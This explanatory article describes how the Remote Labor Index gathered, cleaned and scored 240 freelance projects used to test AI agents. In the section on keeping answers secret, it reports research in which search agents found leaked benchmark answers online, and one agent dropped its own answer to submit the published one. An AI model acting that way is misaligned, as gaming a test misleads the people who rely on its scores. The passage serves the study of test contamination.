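# The real freelance projects used to test AI agents in the Remote Labor Index

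## The study and why it used freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a test of how much paid computer work AI can do on its own. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, published it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already finished for paying clients. The researchers give each project to an AI agent, an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps without a person guiding each one. Human judges then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's.

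Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent they tested completed six of 240 projects (2.5%) to a standard a client would accept. By July 2026 the best published score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, had quoted 16.1% when that result first came out.

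### The makers and their question

The paper has 47 authors, nearly all of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI. The Center is best known for a 2023 open letter on the risk of human extinction from AI. Scale AI is a data annotation firm that pays large numbers of freelancers to label and write the material used to train AI models. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* credits those freelancers with much of the industry's "grunt work". The senior authors include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded Scale AI and has since left. Scale's staff run the human judging, and both organisations keep a public table of scores.

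By 2025 AI models were doing very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Mazeika and colleagues thought there was a lack of evidence that high-scoring models could also do a job. It "remains unclear how these gains translate into economic value and automation", they wrote. They built the index to find out, by giving the models actual jobs. In its newsletter the Center for AI Safety offered the results as a guide for policy, AI research and business, and Hendrycks told Wired that they should give people "much more accurate impressions" of what AI can do.

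Mazeika and colleagues wanted jobs from many trades, partly because of their view of how AI differs from older machines. Electronic calculators took over the work of human calculators but could not do the jobs those people moved on to, because the machines had none of their general abilities. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI developers are trying to build those general abilities. If an AI could do all of today's remote work, and had not merely been fitted to the test, they expect it could probably learn tomorrow's jobs too. This is a conjecture that no collection of past jobs can confirm.

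Both organisations have a stake in the subject. The Center campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Scale AI makes its money from the companies that build it. They interpreted the first result rather differently. Scale AI wrote that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation, and that the more immediate effect would be AI helping people with parts of their work. The Center agreed that agents could automate very little, but it stressed the signs of steady improvement. In 2026 the Center cited the index again in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, alongside figures on job cuts that companies had attributed to AI. News stories about the index often include one of these two interpretations.

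### Earlier tests

Both organisations had helped build the kind of test whose limits they were now pointing out. Hendrycks led the work on *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, a widely used multiple-choice exam, in 2020, and the Center and Scale AI together produced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions that academics wrote for it. Other researchers had made tests that were closer to real work, in which an agent fixes a software bug or navigates a website, but each of these isolates one skill. OpenAI's GDPval, released only weeks before the index, covers many occupations. Experienced professionals wrote its tasks for the test, based on their own work. Mazeika and colleagues consider GDPval the project most similar to their own. They note that AI models were already near human level on it, but that its tasks lean towards writing, web search and administration.

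SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI researchers published in February 2025, had already used real freelance jobs with real prices, though only in software engineering. The Center's description of the index as the first test to collect computer-based projects from the real economy is therefore somewhat too broad. The index added a range of other trades, including many that produce visual or audio work.

### How a freelance marketplace works

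Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients find people to do work at a distance. It is a large market. Upwork's *Annual shareholder report 2025* puts the money that passed through the company's platforms that year at $4.0 billion, with customers in more than 180 countries. (The total includes some extras, such as memberships and payment processing, as well as pay for work.)

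To hire on Upwork, a client usually starts by posting a job. Upwork advises clients to state the project's goal, the files or other results they expect, the deadline, the skills required, the budget and what success would look like. Freelancers reply with proposals, and the client can also search freelancers' profiles, which show past work and client reviews, and invite someone directly. Most clients hire within three days of posting. The client and freelancer then agree on an hourly or fixed-price contract. Under an hourly contract, the freelancer logs time and the client pays each week. Upwork recommends this for ongoing work or work whose scope may change. Under a fixed-price contract, they agree on one sum for a clearly defined result, sometimes split into stages.

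The fixed-price contract is the easier kind to picture as a test. The client puts the payment in escrow, an account that neither side can draw on until the work is done. The freelancer delivers the files, and the client either approves them, which releases the money, or asks for changes. According to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client has 14 days to do this, and another 14 after each revised version. If the client does nothing in that time, Upwork treats the work as approved and pays the freelancer. The client can also add a bonus, pay less than the agreed sum, or cancel. After a cancellation, the freelancer has a week to dispute the loss of payment for work already submitted.

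That last rule matters a little for the index. Payment is good evidence that the work was acceptable, since a dissatisfied client could have objected, but it does not prove that anybody opened the files. Mazeika and colleagues also required that the freelancer's work complete the job as described before they included a project.

### Why a finished job suits a test

A completed freelance job leaves a written request, a price and a set of files that a professional was willing to submit as their own work. Anyone designing a test from scratch would have to invent substitutes for all three.

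A freelance request comes from a client who wants the work done. Someone who needs a product video asks for whatever odd mixture of things the video requires, without trying to make the job easy or hard for a machine. A researcher who invents a task has to guess whether anyone would ever want it done, and is likely to leave out the awkward parts.

Unlike an exam score, the price of a freelance project gives researchers an outside measure of what the work is worth in money. They can add up the value of the jobs an agent completes and compare the cost of running the agent with what the freelancer charged. In some cases, no client paid for the work, so the price is the professional's own estimate of a fair charge for redoing it.

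The professional's finished files may be the most useful part of each project. They show that a person could do the job, which is not certain for every invented problem. They also give the judges something to compare the AI's work with. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a logo has no single right answer. Two good designers given the same request will draw different logos, and a client might be happy with either. The judges can therefore ask whether the AI's version would have served the client as well as the professional's.

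Salaried work would have been harder to use. O\*NET, the standard database of American occupations, describes the ongoing duties of people in long-term jobs, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions". Every office worker does that, and it is never finished, so nobody can grade the result. Mazeika and colleagues decided that O\*NET fitted their material poorly. A freelance job has a beginning and an end, and one person normally does all of it. Scale AI mainly liked freelance jobs because they test whether an AI can "be the freelancer" from start to finish, while much other testing covers only whether it can help with part of a job.

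The same neatness is also the main objection to the design. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index together with GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect better scores to go along with real usefulness, but they point out that the tasks in all three tests are well defined and relatively self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. On the freelance marketplace, a client and a freelancer may exchange messages, talk on a video call and go through several rounds of changes between the job post and the payment. In the index, the agent receives its instructions once, may not ask questions and gets no comments from a client before the judges see its work.

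### What a project contains and how the score works

In the index, a project is one test item with three parts. The brief describes what to make and which files to hand in. The input files are the material supplied with it, such as photographs, a voice recording or a spreadsheet. The human deliverable is the set of finished files that a professional made, and it serves as the standard of comparison. In one project, for example, the brief calls for an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, the only input file is a voice-over recording, and the human deliverable is the professional's finished video.

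The agent receives the brief and the input files but not the human deliverable. The professional who did the work gave the researchers both the brief and the files, so they should contain what a competent person needs. An agent's failure is therefore hard to attribute to missing information.

The main score is the automation rate, which is the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The judges imagine themselves as a client with no unusual tastes who ordered the project, such as the tree-care advertisement, and do not consult the person who actually ordered it. They compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered, including any small faults, so the AI's work does not have to be perfect.

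The automation rate gives no credit for partial work, so a video that breaks off halfway counts the same as an empty folder. This makes the rate a harsh measure of an agent that is useful but unreliable, since a human designer might gladly complete a half-finished draft. Each project also counts equally, whatever it cost, so a small job adds as much to the rate as one that took weeks. The median project cost $200 and took a professional 11.5 hours.

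## How the projects were gathered from freelancers

Mazeika and colleagues first decided which kinds of work to ask for, then hired freelancers on Upwork and bought copies of work the freelancers had already done. They call this approach "bottom-up" because it started with individual professionals who were willing and authorised to hand over past work, rather than with Upwork's records. They later added a smaller number of projects from elsewhere.

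### Which kinds of work qualified

Upwork sorts jobs into 12 groups, such as Legal, and divides those into 64 categories, such as Photography, Web Development and Chemical Engineering. Mazeika and colleagues drew up nine criteria and dropped the categories that did not meet them. Most of the criteria follow from the test's setup, in which an agent works alone from a fixed set of files and judges view the results in a web browser.

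This rules out physical labour, so the researchers dropped Photography, which requires going somewhere with a camera. They also wanted categories in which most of the work consists of projects with a definite end. They dropped Customer Service & Tech Support because someone who answers a company's support requests month after month never has a final set of files to hand over.

One freelancer also had to be able to do the work alone, which excluded project management. The work could not require talking to the client, and the researchers give tutoring as an example of work that does. The category Language Tutoring & Interpretation was still included, and some of the finished projects come from it. Presumably these jobs do not involve a live lesson.

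The researchers also excluded work on a client's live services. Testing a client's website for faults, for example, requires the site itself, which can't be supplied in a folder of input files. They also rejected jobs that involve scraping (using a program to copy information from web pages) without permission, by which they mean scraping sites that forbid bots or have little traffic. Copying every entry from a small local business directory would be excluded for this reason. None of the categories they dropped is mainly about scraping, so this rule probably excluded only individual jobs, if any.

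Judges had to be able to start assessing the results immediately. This ruled out search engine optimisation, the work of getting a website to appear higher in search results, because its effects take time to show. A project could still take a judge a long time to examine. Judges also had to be able to see the results in their browser, so desktop applications, which a user has to install, were excluded. So was back-end development, the code that runs on a website's server and produces little to see on screen.

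Mazeika and colleagues left out Content Writing and related categories because AI models could already do many of the projects in them, so including them "would not provide much information". This removed work on which agents would have scored well. They also left out most legal categories because legal documents tend to contain personal information.

The researchers add that they used AI's existing abilities as a reason to exclude only whole categories of work, not individual projects within the remaining categories. If a test maker removes every item that current models can solve, those models are bound to score low. Some filtering of that kind happens with other tests. Brand and Burnham report that the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, used AI models to help make its tasks harder, and that the effect on realism is unclear.

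In all, the appendix to the paper names 18 dropped categories:

| Upwork group | Categories dropped |
|---|---|
| Accounting and Consulting | Personal & Professional Coaching; Recruiting & Human Resources |
| Admin Support | Project Management |
| Customer Service | Community Management & Tagging; Customer Service & Tech Support |
| Design and Creative | Performing Arts; Photography |
| Legal | International & Immigration Law; Public Law |
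| Sales and Marketing | Digital Marketing; Marketing, PR & Brand Strategy |
| Web, Mobile, and Software Development | Desktop Application Development; Mobile Development; Product Management & Scrum; QA Testing |
| Writing | Content Writing; Professional & Business Writing; Sales & Marketing Copywriting |

This stage removed all of Customer Service and everything in Writing except Editing & Proofreading. It removed nothing from Engineering and Architecture, Data Science and Analytics, IT and Networking, or Translation. The paper does not match each dropped category to a criterion, so some of the reasons are guesses. Performing Arts, for example, could have failed because the work is physical or because many performers work in groups.

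The number of remaining categories is also uncertain. Subtracting 18 from 64 leaves 46, but the appendix gives the total as 45 and the main text gives it as 43. The legal categories may account for part of the discrepancy. Mazeika and colleagues write that they excluded "most" of them, yet they list only two of the four. If they also excluded Finance & Tax Law but forgot to list it, "most" would be right and the total would be 45, though this would not explain the 43. The discrepancy does not change any agent's score, since the finished projects come from just 23 categories, but it prevents outsiders from knowing exactly which kinds of work the researchers sought.

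### Recruiting the freelancers

The researchers then advertised on Upwork as any client would, with a job post for each eligible category seeking people who would sell samples of their past work. Their example posts, for 3D animation, mechanical engineering and presentation design, are narrower than the official categories, so some posts may have covered only part of a category. Mazeika and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full list of posts, but the list is not there.

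Publishing one post per category is a simple way to get variety. It does not reproduce the proportions of the market, because a rare speciality gets as many posts as a common one. The number of samples from each post depended on who replied and what they had to sell.

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts who specialised in the relevant fields. On average, they had worked 2,341 hours on Upwork, completed 89 jobs and earned $23,364. That is roughly $260 per job, which suggests that a typical recruit had gained experience through many fairly small jobs. But the paper gives no medians, and a few very busy freelancers could have raised all three averages.

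Brand and Burnham write in a note to their review that all the freelancers had at least 2,000 hours and $23,000 in earnings when they completed the projects. This looks like a misreading of the averages. If everyone had earned at least $23,000, the average of $23,364 would be only $364 above the minimum, so nearly all 358 freelancers would have had to earn almost the same amount. Some must have earned much less than the average.

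Their note also assumes that the freelancers had this experience when they did the work. Mazeika and colleagues do not say so, and the figures more likely describe the freelancers when the researchers hired them. The samples were old work, and most of those with known dates were from the previous five years. A designer with 2,000 hours of experience in 2025 might have sold the researchers something from their first few months on the site. That work would still have had to be good enough to complete the job, but the averages do not show how experienced the freelancers were when they made their samples.

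### Buying old work

The researchers collected 550 work samples from the 358 freelancers, or about one and a half each. They paid between $15 and $200 per sample, and $41 on average, for a total of roughly $22,500. The average project in the finished index has a value of about $630, but the researchers were paying freelancers only to find the old files, supply the client's instructions, and report how long the job took and what it paid, not to do the job again.

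The low price raises a question about quality. Brand and Burnham think the public examples look reasonable, but they point out that poorly paid contributors may not take the trouble to make a task realistic, so some of the nuance of the original job could be missing. A client's instructions often build up over weeks of messages, and someone who is paid $41 has little reason to reread them all. The same worry applies to the other two tests in their review, for which they could not find out what contributors were paid. For the index, at least, the researchers went back to freelancers for missing material and rejected many samples when they cleaned the collection.

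Another problem is that freelancers had at least some choice over which projects to offer. People asked for samples of their work usually send something they are proud of. If that happened here, the human deliverables are better than ordinary freelance work, and the agents are held to a slightly higher standard than a real client would set. The opposite is also possible, since $41 might persuade someone to offer a small, forgettable job but not their best one. The paper does not describe how the freelancers chose.

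Freelancers also needed the right to sell their samples, since a client who pays for a logo or a building plan may own it or may have asked the freelancer to keep it private. Mazeika and colleagues included a sample only if the freelancer explicitly confirmed having the rights to it. They don't mention checking with clients, so the protection depends on freelancers having understood their contracts and answered honestly. The rule probably also excluded a lot of confidential work, such as plans for unreleased products.

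### Long-tail projects

A few kinds of freelance work are very common, and many others are rare. A search that follows Upwork's categories will tend to find the common kinds. To cover some of the rare ones, Mazeika and colleagues collected what they call long-tail projects, using the same nine criteria.

The researchers also hired freelancers to supply samples of work that doesn't fit any of Upwork's categories, and they commissioned new work for the study. Together, these two methods produced only seven projects. The commissioned projects have more in common with GDPval's specially written tasks than with the rest of the index. A professional was paid to do the work, but no outside client had asked for it.

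The larger part, 33 projects, came from the open internet. The researchers looked for high-quality digital work that people had put online, then asked its creators for permission to use it, the number of hours it had taken and the value of their labour. They kept only the pieces for which they got all three. Because they looked for high-quality examples, these projects may be more polished than what an average client gets.

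Using work from the internet creates a risk that agents will find the answers there, since they can browse the web and some of the long-tail human deliverables are visible online. Mazeika and colleagues say that an agent could not download any of these and submit it as the complete deliverable. They also block the agents from visiting some websites. Brand and Burnham note that web archives and other sites may hold copies that the block does not cover, but they expect the overall effect to be small. Any such leak would inflate the agents' scores, so it could not explain the low scores of 2025.

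### How many projects came from each source

Mazeika and colleagues report that 207 projects came from the job posts on Upwork, 7 from the additional freelance samples and custom work, and 33 from work found online. These add up to 247, but the finished index has 240 projects. The caption for the paper's diagram of the process, from sourcing to cleaning, gives no counts, and the appendix doesn't explain the difference.

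The 33 may already include the 7, in which case 26 projects would have come from the internet, and 207 and 33 would make exactly 240. But the paper describes the 33 as "additional", which counts against this. The researchers may instead have counted before their last round of checks, when they removed some projects that had turned out to be unsuitable, and seven may have gone then. Either way, between 200 and 207 of the 240 projects, or about 85%, came through the Upwork posts.

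Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the web page with the table of scores, gives a simpler account in which filtering reduced 550 projects from the 358 freelancers to 240. This account omits the long-tail projects and makes the filtering look less strict than it was, because the work found online was never among the 550. If 207 of the freelancers' samples survived, the researchers kept about 38% of what they had bought, not the 44% that the simpler account implies.

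### Which projects clients paid for

In the appendix to the paper, Mazeika and colleagues say only that clients paid for the majority of the projects. Some of the prices are the professionals' own estimates, so the projects' combined price of $143,991 mixes real earnings with estimates. Scale AI's announcement of the index was therefore not quite right to describe the whole collection as "real-world, paid freelance projects" or to say that the freelancers had "earned a combined $143,991".

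| Source | Stated number | Did a client pay for the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the Upwork job posts | 207 | Probably in most cases, but the paper gives no number |
| Freelance samples outside Upwork's categories, and custom work | 7 | Not for the custom work, which the researchers ordered; unclear for the samples |
| Work found online | 33 | Unclear; the authors told the researchers what their labour was worth |

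A "majority" could mean as few as 121 projects. The number is probably much higher, since freelancers with dozens of past jobs would mostly have paid work to sell. But a freelancer's samples can also include pieces made for practice or to attract clients, and some of the work found online may have been done for a paying client. Outsiders cannot check the number because 230 of the projects are secret.

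Even where a client did pay, the evidence is usually the freelancer's own report. *UpBench* (2025), another test of AI agents on Upwork jobs, has stronger evidence because it starts with completed jobs that have verified client payments. It includes only fixed-price jobs with a single stage and clear requirements, and excludes hourly work because its scope and the quality of its outcome are harder to determine. Expert freelancers then checked whether each job post contained enough information to do the work.

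But those experts had only the job post and new material made for the test. They could not see what the original freelancer had delivered or the messages between freelancer and client. Mazeika and colleagues had to rely on the freelancers' own reports of what they were paid, but in return they got the finished work that the judges use for comparison.

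## How work samples were turned into test projects

The past work that freelancers sent in was not ready to use as a test. A folder might lack a photograph the client had sent separately, show the client's face, or contain files that only a specialist design program could open. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the collection several times, checking each sample's brief, input files and finished work. They fixed problems where they could and rejected the samples they couldn't fix. They then put the accepted projects into a common format and removed some more in a final review.

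A project had to meet seven criteria. It needed complete instructions, no sensitive personal information about the client, a human deliverable that fulfilled the instructions, good-quality input files, wording close to what the freelancer had sent, a standard structure, and files that judges could view in a browser.

This process reduced the 550 samples and the long-tail work to 240 projects. The researchers do not report how many samples failed each check, so outsiders can't tell which criteria excluded the most work. They acknowledge that the filtering slightly changed the mix of projects.

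### Filling gaps in the material

The brief and input files had to contain everything needed to do the work. If something was missing or unclear, the researchers asked the freelancer. The brief for one public project, an apartment redesign, explains how to read the room numbers on the official floor plan and mentions a door between the living room and the veranda. These details may have been added to answer questions a careful designer would ask, or they may have been in the client's original request.

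Follow-up questions probably make some briefs clearer than the ones the freelancers started with. A designer might learn about the veranda door only after a few messages with the client, whereas the agent gets this detail at the start.

The agent also gets no irrelevant files. Brand and Burnham contrast this with office work, where people must find what they need among many documents and programs. APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and half-finished work from unrelated projects to imitate that mess. Brand and Burnham think the index's tidy folders are more realistic for freelancing, since a freelancer usually starts a job with much less background material than an employee has.

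One public project seems not to follow the completeness rule strictly. It asks for a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" and supplies the recording as a YouTube link, so the project would lose its main source if someone took the video down. Brand and Burnham found a similar problem in GDPval, where two tasks had web links that had stopped working properly.

The quality rule dealt mostly with poor copies. When a freelancer sent a screenshot or a low-resolution image, the researchers asked for a better version, because an agent might misread a measurement on a blurred plan and fail for a reason unrelated to its ability. They did not clean up source material that was rough to begin with, so the apartment's floor plan is still a scan of an official drawing.

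### Removing the client's identity

To anonymise the projects, Mazeika and colleagues blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. Sometimes they removed information without replacing it. Invented names keep a project usable, because an advertisement needs a company to advertise and a designer needs to know how much room the name takes up.

The researchers applied this rule to the human deliverables as well as the input files, so the finished work that judges see can differ a little from what the client received. Changing a company name on the back page of a brochure hardly matters, but in a logo the name may be most of the design, and changing it could mean redrawing the freelancer's work. The researchers do not explain how they handled such cases.

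Brand and Burnham point out that removing personal and confidential details may also make data simpler. A real customer list, for example, might contain three spellings of the same person's name. If someone replaces them with neat invented names, the agent no longer has to notice that the three entries belong together. This is probably a minor concern for most of the index, which is largely visual and audio work, but it could make some data projects easier.

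### Matching the brief to the finished work

Each human deliverable had to complete the project well enough for a reasonable client to accept it. Mazeika and colleagues consider this often guaranteed for jobs that clients had paid for. For the other jobs, they had no client decision to rely on.

Sometimes the freelancer had made more than the test required. The researchers kept some of these projects but left the extra features out of the brief. In a note that pops up when a judge opens the project, they tell the judge to ignore those features in the human deliverable and not to expect them from the AI. Fewer than 20 of the 240 projects have a judge's note of any kind.

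The notes stop judges from penalising an agent for omitting features it wasn't asked to make. But they also mean that the test covers less work than the original job. The freelancer's reported price and hours presumably still include the extra features, so an agent that completes one of these projects would get credit for slightly more paid work than it did.

The brief came from the freelancer rather than the client, which is a larger departure from the original job. The researchers tried to stay as close as possible to what freelancers sent them and to keep the client's phrasing where they could. This limited their own changes, but it couldn't correct anything the freelancer had already left out or tidied up. Because the freelancer already knew how the job had turned out, the brief may also describe the result more precisely than the client could have at the start.

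The published briefs vary a good deal, which is weak evidence that the researchers did not rewrite them all themselves. The brief for a set of animations of wireless earbuds is short, opens with "We need" and contains a grammatical slip ("videos that effectively communicates"). The one for a browser game is much longer and has separate headings for physics, sound and controls. The public files do not include the clients' original messages for comparison.

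The origin of the briefs is less clear for the work that the researchers found online. They write that, for every project, the professional who made the human deliverable also supplied the brief and input files. But when they describe contacting the creators of online work, they don't mention asking for either. Clients may never have requested some of these pieces, in which case someone would have had to write a brief for the test.

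### The finished package

Every brief in the index has the same three main headings:

- **Work description** explains what the client wants.
- **Provided material** lists the input files and what each one shows.
- **Deliverables** lists the files to hand in, often with their formats.

In the earbuds project, for example, the provided material includes photographs of the earbuds from the back, front and top. The deliverables are five short video clips and 3D models of the earbuds and their case.

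The ten public projects show how the researchers store all this. They are on Hugging Face, a website where AI researchers share models and datasets. The Center for AI Safety's *The RLI public set* numbers the project folders from `public_001` to `public_010` and gives each the same layout:

```
public_001/
    human_deliverable/
    project/
        brief.md
        inputs/
```

Anyone running the test can give an agent the `project` folder and withhold `human_deliverable`. Scale AI also counts the reported price and working time as part of each project, but the published layout has no separate place for them.

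The judges have to be able to open every file in a browser-based viewer that the researchers built for the index. The researchers converted some files that the viewer could not display, such as Adobe Illustrator drawings, which they turned into PDFs that keep the separate layers. They also extended the viewer, often because a project used a new type of file. If neither approach worked, they rejected the project.

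Converting a file can remove things a client would care about. For example, a designer who buys an Illustrator file may want to edit it later, and a PDF can be harder to edit. The viewer also doesn't fully support complicated layer effects in Photoshop files, so judges may see a slightly different image from the one the freelancer made.

### Keeping the answers secret

A test like this can leak if a model sees the projects during training or an agent finds the answers on the web while it works.

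Mazeika and colleagues released only 10 projects and kept the other 230 private to prevent models from training on them. Scale AI says that future models might accidentally train on the public projects, but that all official scores come from the private ones.

The published scores do not fit that statement. Scale AI lists results of 2.50% and 8.33%, which match 6 and 20 projects out of 240. No whole number of projects out of 230 gives either figure. The public projects therefore seem to count towards the scores. If a model had learned to reproduce all ten, its automation rate could rise by up to 4.2 percentage points, which is more than any agent scored in 2025.

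There is no sign that this has happened. The apartment project is public, and the Center for AI Safety reported in July 2026 that the leading agent's attempt at it was still not good enough for a client to accept. Even so, leaving the public projects out of the score would remove the doubt with almost no downside.

Testing a commercial model also partly exposes the private projects, because the researchers normally have to send the brief and input files to the servers of the company that runs it. They do not have to send the human professional's deliverable, so the company would not see it.

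To prevent leaks through the web, Mazeika and colleagues rely partly on the briefs being impossible to find with a search. Only the private briefs can still meet this condition, because the public ones are on Hugging Face. The invented company names probably help too, because an agent that searches for the company in its brief is less likely to reach the real client's website or the freelancer's portfolio.

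The block on certain websites is a weaker guard because it can miss copies elsewhere, as Brand and Burnham warned in their review for the research group Epoch AI. Research on other tests has shown that this is a real problem.

A few months earlier, four researchers at Scale AI, one of whom also worked on the index, had studied how search agents can find test answers online. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents made by Perplexity on three sets of exam-style questions, including *Humanity's Last Exam*. For about 3% of that exam's questions, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face with the answers included. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw the published one and submitted that instead.

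When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. They note that research papers, blogs and copies of the dataset on other websites could still contain the answers.

The problem was much worse for some older medical tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. Exam-preparation websites and forums often repost such questions, so checking only well-known dataset sites will miss many of the leaks.

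However, a leak does not always change the score much. On 100 questions from another medical test, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer 60% of the time. It scored 99% with web search, but it could already answer 97% of the questions correctly without it.

These studies show that a blocklist is unreliable, but their numbers do not apply to the index. An agent that finds the answer to a multiple-choice question only has to copy a single letter, while an architecture project may require plans, 3D files and several matching images. A picture of the finished building would help, but the agent would still have to make the files. Since most briefs are also secret, it is reasonable to expect, as Brand and Burnham do, that leaks have a fairly small effect.

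Wang and colleagues recommend keeping tests private and having agents search a closed collection of documents instead of the open web. They also want developers to publish the searches agents make and the pages they visit, so that others can look for leaks. The index uses private projects but lets agents browse the web. A closed collection would be safer, but it would deny agents the open web, which freelancers can use for the same work.

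## The trades and file formats covered

The 240 finished projects are mostly design, media and building work. Most produce something to look at, listen to or play, such as a video, a 3D model or a piece of music, and far fewer produce a written report. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the rule that judges must be able to see or hear the results. Leaving out most kinds of writing also contributed.

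### What the freelancers make

The researchers sorted the projects by Upwork category. The categories are easier to take in as eight broad kinds of work, which are not Upwork's own groups:

| Kind of work | What a freelancer makes | Upwork categories |
|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | Advertisements, explainers and short product clips | Video & Animation |
| 3D modelling and engineering drawing | Exact models of objects, such as a ring or a machine part | 3D Modeling & CAD |
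| Graphic and product design | Logos, brochures, slides, illustrations and designs for new products | Graphic & Editorial Design; Presentation Design; Branding & Logo Design; Art & Illustration; Product Design |
| Architecture and interiors | Floor plans, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of rooms | Building & Landscape Architecture; Interior & Trade Show Design |
| Audio and music | Sound effects, edited recordings and original music | Audio & Music Production |
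| Games and web | Browser games, game characters and scenery, websites | Game Design & Development; NFT, AR/VR & Game Art; Web Development; Web & Mobile Design |
| Data, research and office work | Spreadsheets, charts, transcripts, market reports and business advice | Data Analysis & Testing; Data Extraction/ETL; Data Entry & Transcription Services; Market Research & Product Reviews; Management Consulting & Analysis |
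| Law and translation | Contracts, translated documents and probably language-learning material | Corporate & Contract Law; Translation & Localization Services; Language Tutoring & Interpretation |

CAD (computer-aided design) means drawing an object on a computer with exact measurements, often for manufacturing. ETL (extract, transform, load) means taking data from one place, reorganising it and putting it somewhere else.

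Language Tutoring & Interpretation is an unusual category here because the researchers excluded live lessons. At least one project probably involves flashcards, which a language tutor might well sell. The judges' viewer can open decks from Anki, a flashcard program for memorising vocabulary and other facts, and the researchers often added a file type to the viewer because a project needed it.

Many projects could go in more than one category. The earbuds project asks for both animations and 3D models. The Center for AI Safety labels the apartment redesign as architecture, although Upwork has a separate category for interiors. The researchers also bought a few samples because they fit no Upwork category, and presumably put them in the nearest one. The share of each trade is therefore a little approximate.

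### The largest trades

Mazeika and colleagues give percentages for the seven largest categories. The last column converts these into projects and may be off by one or so because of rounding:

| Category | Share | Projects (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Video & Animation | 13% | 31 |
| 3D Modeling & CAD | 12% | 29 |
| Graphic design | 11% | 26 |
| Game Design & Development | 10% | 24 |
| Audio, without music composition | 10% | 24 |
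| Building & Landscape Architecture | 7% | 17 |
| Product Design | 6% | 14 |

The researchers separated music composition, which makes up roughly 6% of the projects, from other audio work because writing a tune takes very different skills from, say, removing the vocals from a recording. Upwork groups them together as Audio & Music Production, which would be the largest category in the index, at about 16%.

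The seven categories and music composition cover about three quarters of the projects. The other 15 categories on the researchers' list share the remaining projects, roughly 60 in total, or four each on average. They include all the data, research, office, law and translation work, along with illustration, logos, interiors and websites.

The rarer trades have so few projects that it is hard to tell how good an agent is at any one of them. If there are four contract law projects, for instance, a single success would raise an agent's score in that trade from 0% to 25%. The index is much better suited to measuring overall performance.

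More than 20 of the categories that the researchers had considered suitable are missing from the final list, including Accounting & Bookkeeping, Ecommerce Development, everything in IT and Networking, and most branches of engineering. Some of that work may be listed under another category. For example, the researchers advertised for mechanical engineers, and a drawing of a machine part could easily count as CAD. They do not say whether the other categories are missing because freelancers had no suitable projects to sell or because the projects failed later checks.

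### How many categories there are

The researchers write that the projects come from 23 categories in nine of Upwork's 12 major groups, and Scale AI also gives 23 categories. But the list in the paper's appendix has only 22 entries, in eight groups. None are from Customer Service, IT and Networking, Sales and Marketing, or Writing. The paper does not explain why the counts differ.

The researchers may have left a category off the list by mistake. If it came from a ninth group, adding it would correct both the category count and the group count. The missing category could be Editing & Proofreading (the only Writing category they had kept), Lead Generation & Telemarketing, or anything in IT and Networking.

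The figure of 23 may also come from counting music composition separately, as the researchers did for the percentages. Or someone may have counted categories by the commas in the list, which gives one too many because "NFT, AR/VR & Game Art" is a single category. Neither explanation accounts for a ninth group.

The list also has separate entries for Graphic & Editorial Design and Presentation Design, which Upwork treats as one category. By Upwork's count, the list contains 21 categories rather than the stated 23. How the researchers label the projects does not affect the automation rate.

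### Why the researchers used Upwork's categories

The main alternative was O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Its work activities are so general that a test could include many of them and still cover very few trades. Three animation projects might involve retrieving information, reading instructions and preparing files, but they would not test whether an agent could draw a floor plan.

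Sorting the projects by O\*NET occupation would cause a different problem, because each occupation covers far more than a single freelance job. An architect, for example, may meet clients, visit building sites and supervise other people's work, while the freelancer in an architecture project may have sold only the drawings. Listing that project under "architect" would make the index appear to test much more of the job than it does.

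Upwork's categories are closer to what clients buy, but they are uneven. Most contain several distinct types of work, as the researchers acknowledge, so the number of categories only roughly indicates how varied the projects are.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, with at least 30 tasks for each occupation. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI used official statistics, including O\*NET's task descriptions, to find occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. It had an AI model classify tasks as mainly physical or mainly digital.

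When a benchmark starts with occupations, its results can be compared with official figures on how many people do each job and what they earn. This is harder with the index because official statistics do not count workers by Upwork category.

### File formats

Mazeika and colleagues report that the projects contain 72 distinct file types, compared with 24 in GDPval. The count includes both the input files and the human deliverables. It somewhat exaggerates the variety of the work, because one browser game can add separate types for its text, layout, code, pictures and sounds. Still, the formats do vary more than in GDPval, where the output is typically a Microsoft Office file, according to Brand and Burnham. They also note that about 90% of the tasks in APEX-Agents call for a text response.

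Some of the index's files are documents, such as PDFs and spreadsheets. Others are videos, usually in a common format like MP4, or sound recordings. The viewer also opens MIDI files, which store the notes of a piece of music instead of its sound, so a musician can change the instrument or correct a wrong note.

Design files often hold more than the finished picture. A Photoshop file can keep the text, the background and each object in separate layers, so the client can change the price on a poster without redrawing the rest. A vector file stores shapes as geometry, which keeps a logo sharp whether it is printed on a business card or a van. An ordinary image stores a grid of coloured dots and becomes blurry when enlarged.

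An AI agent may deliver attractive work in the wrong file format. If a brief asks for a logo as a vector file and the agent uses an image generator to produce a raster image, the client has not received what they ordered. The training material for judges lists this as a common fault in AI work.

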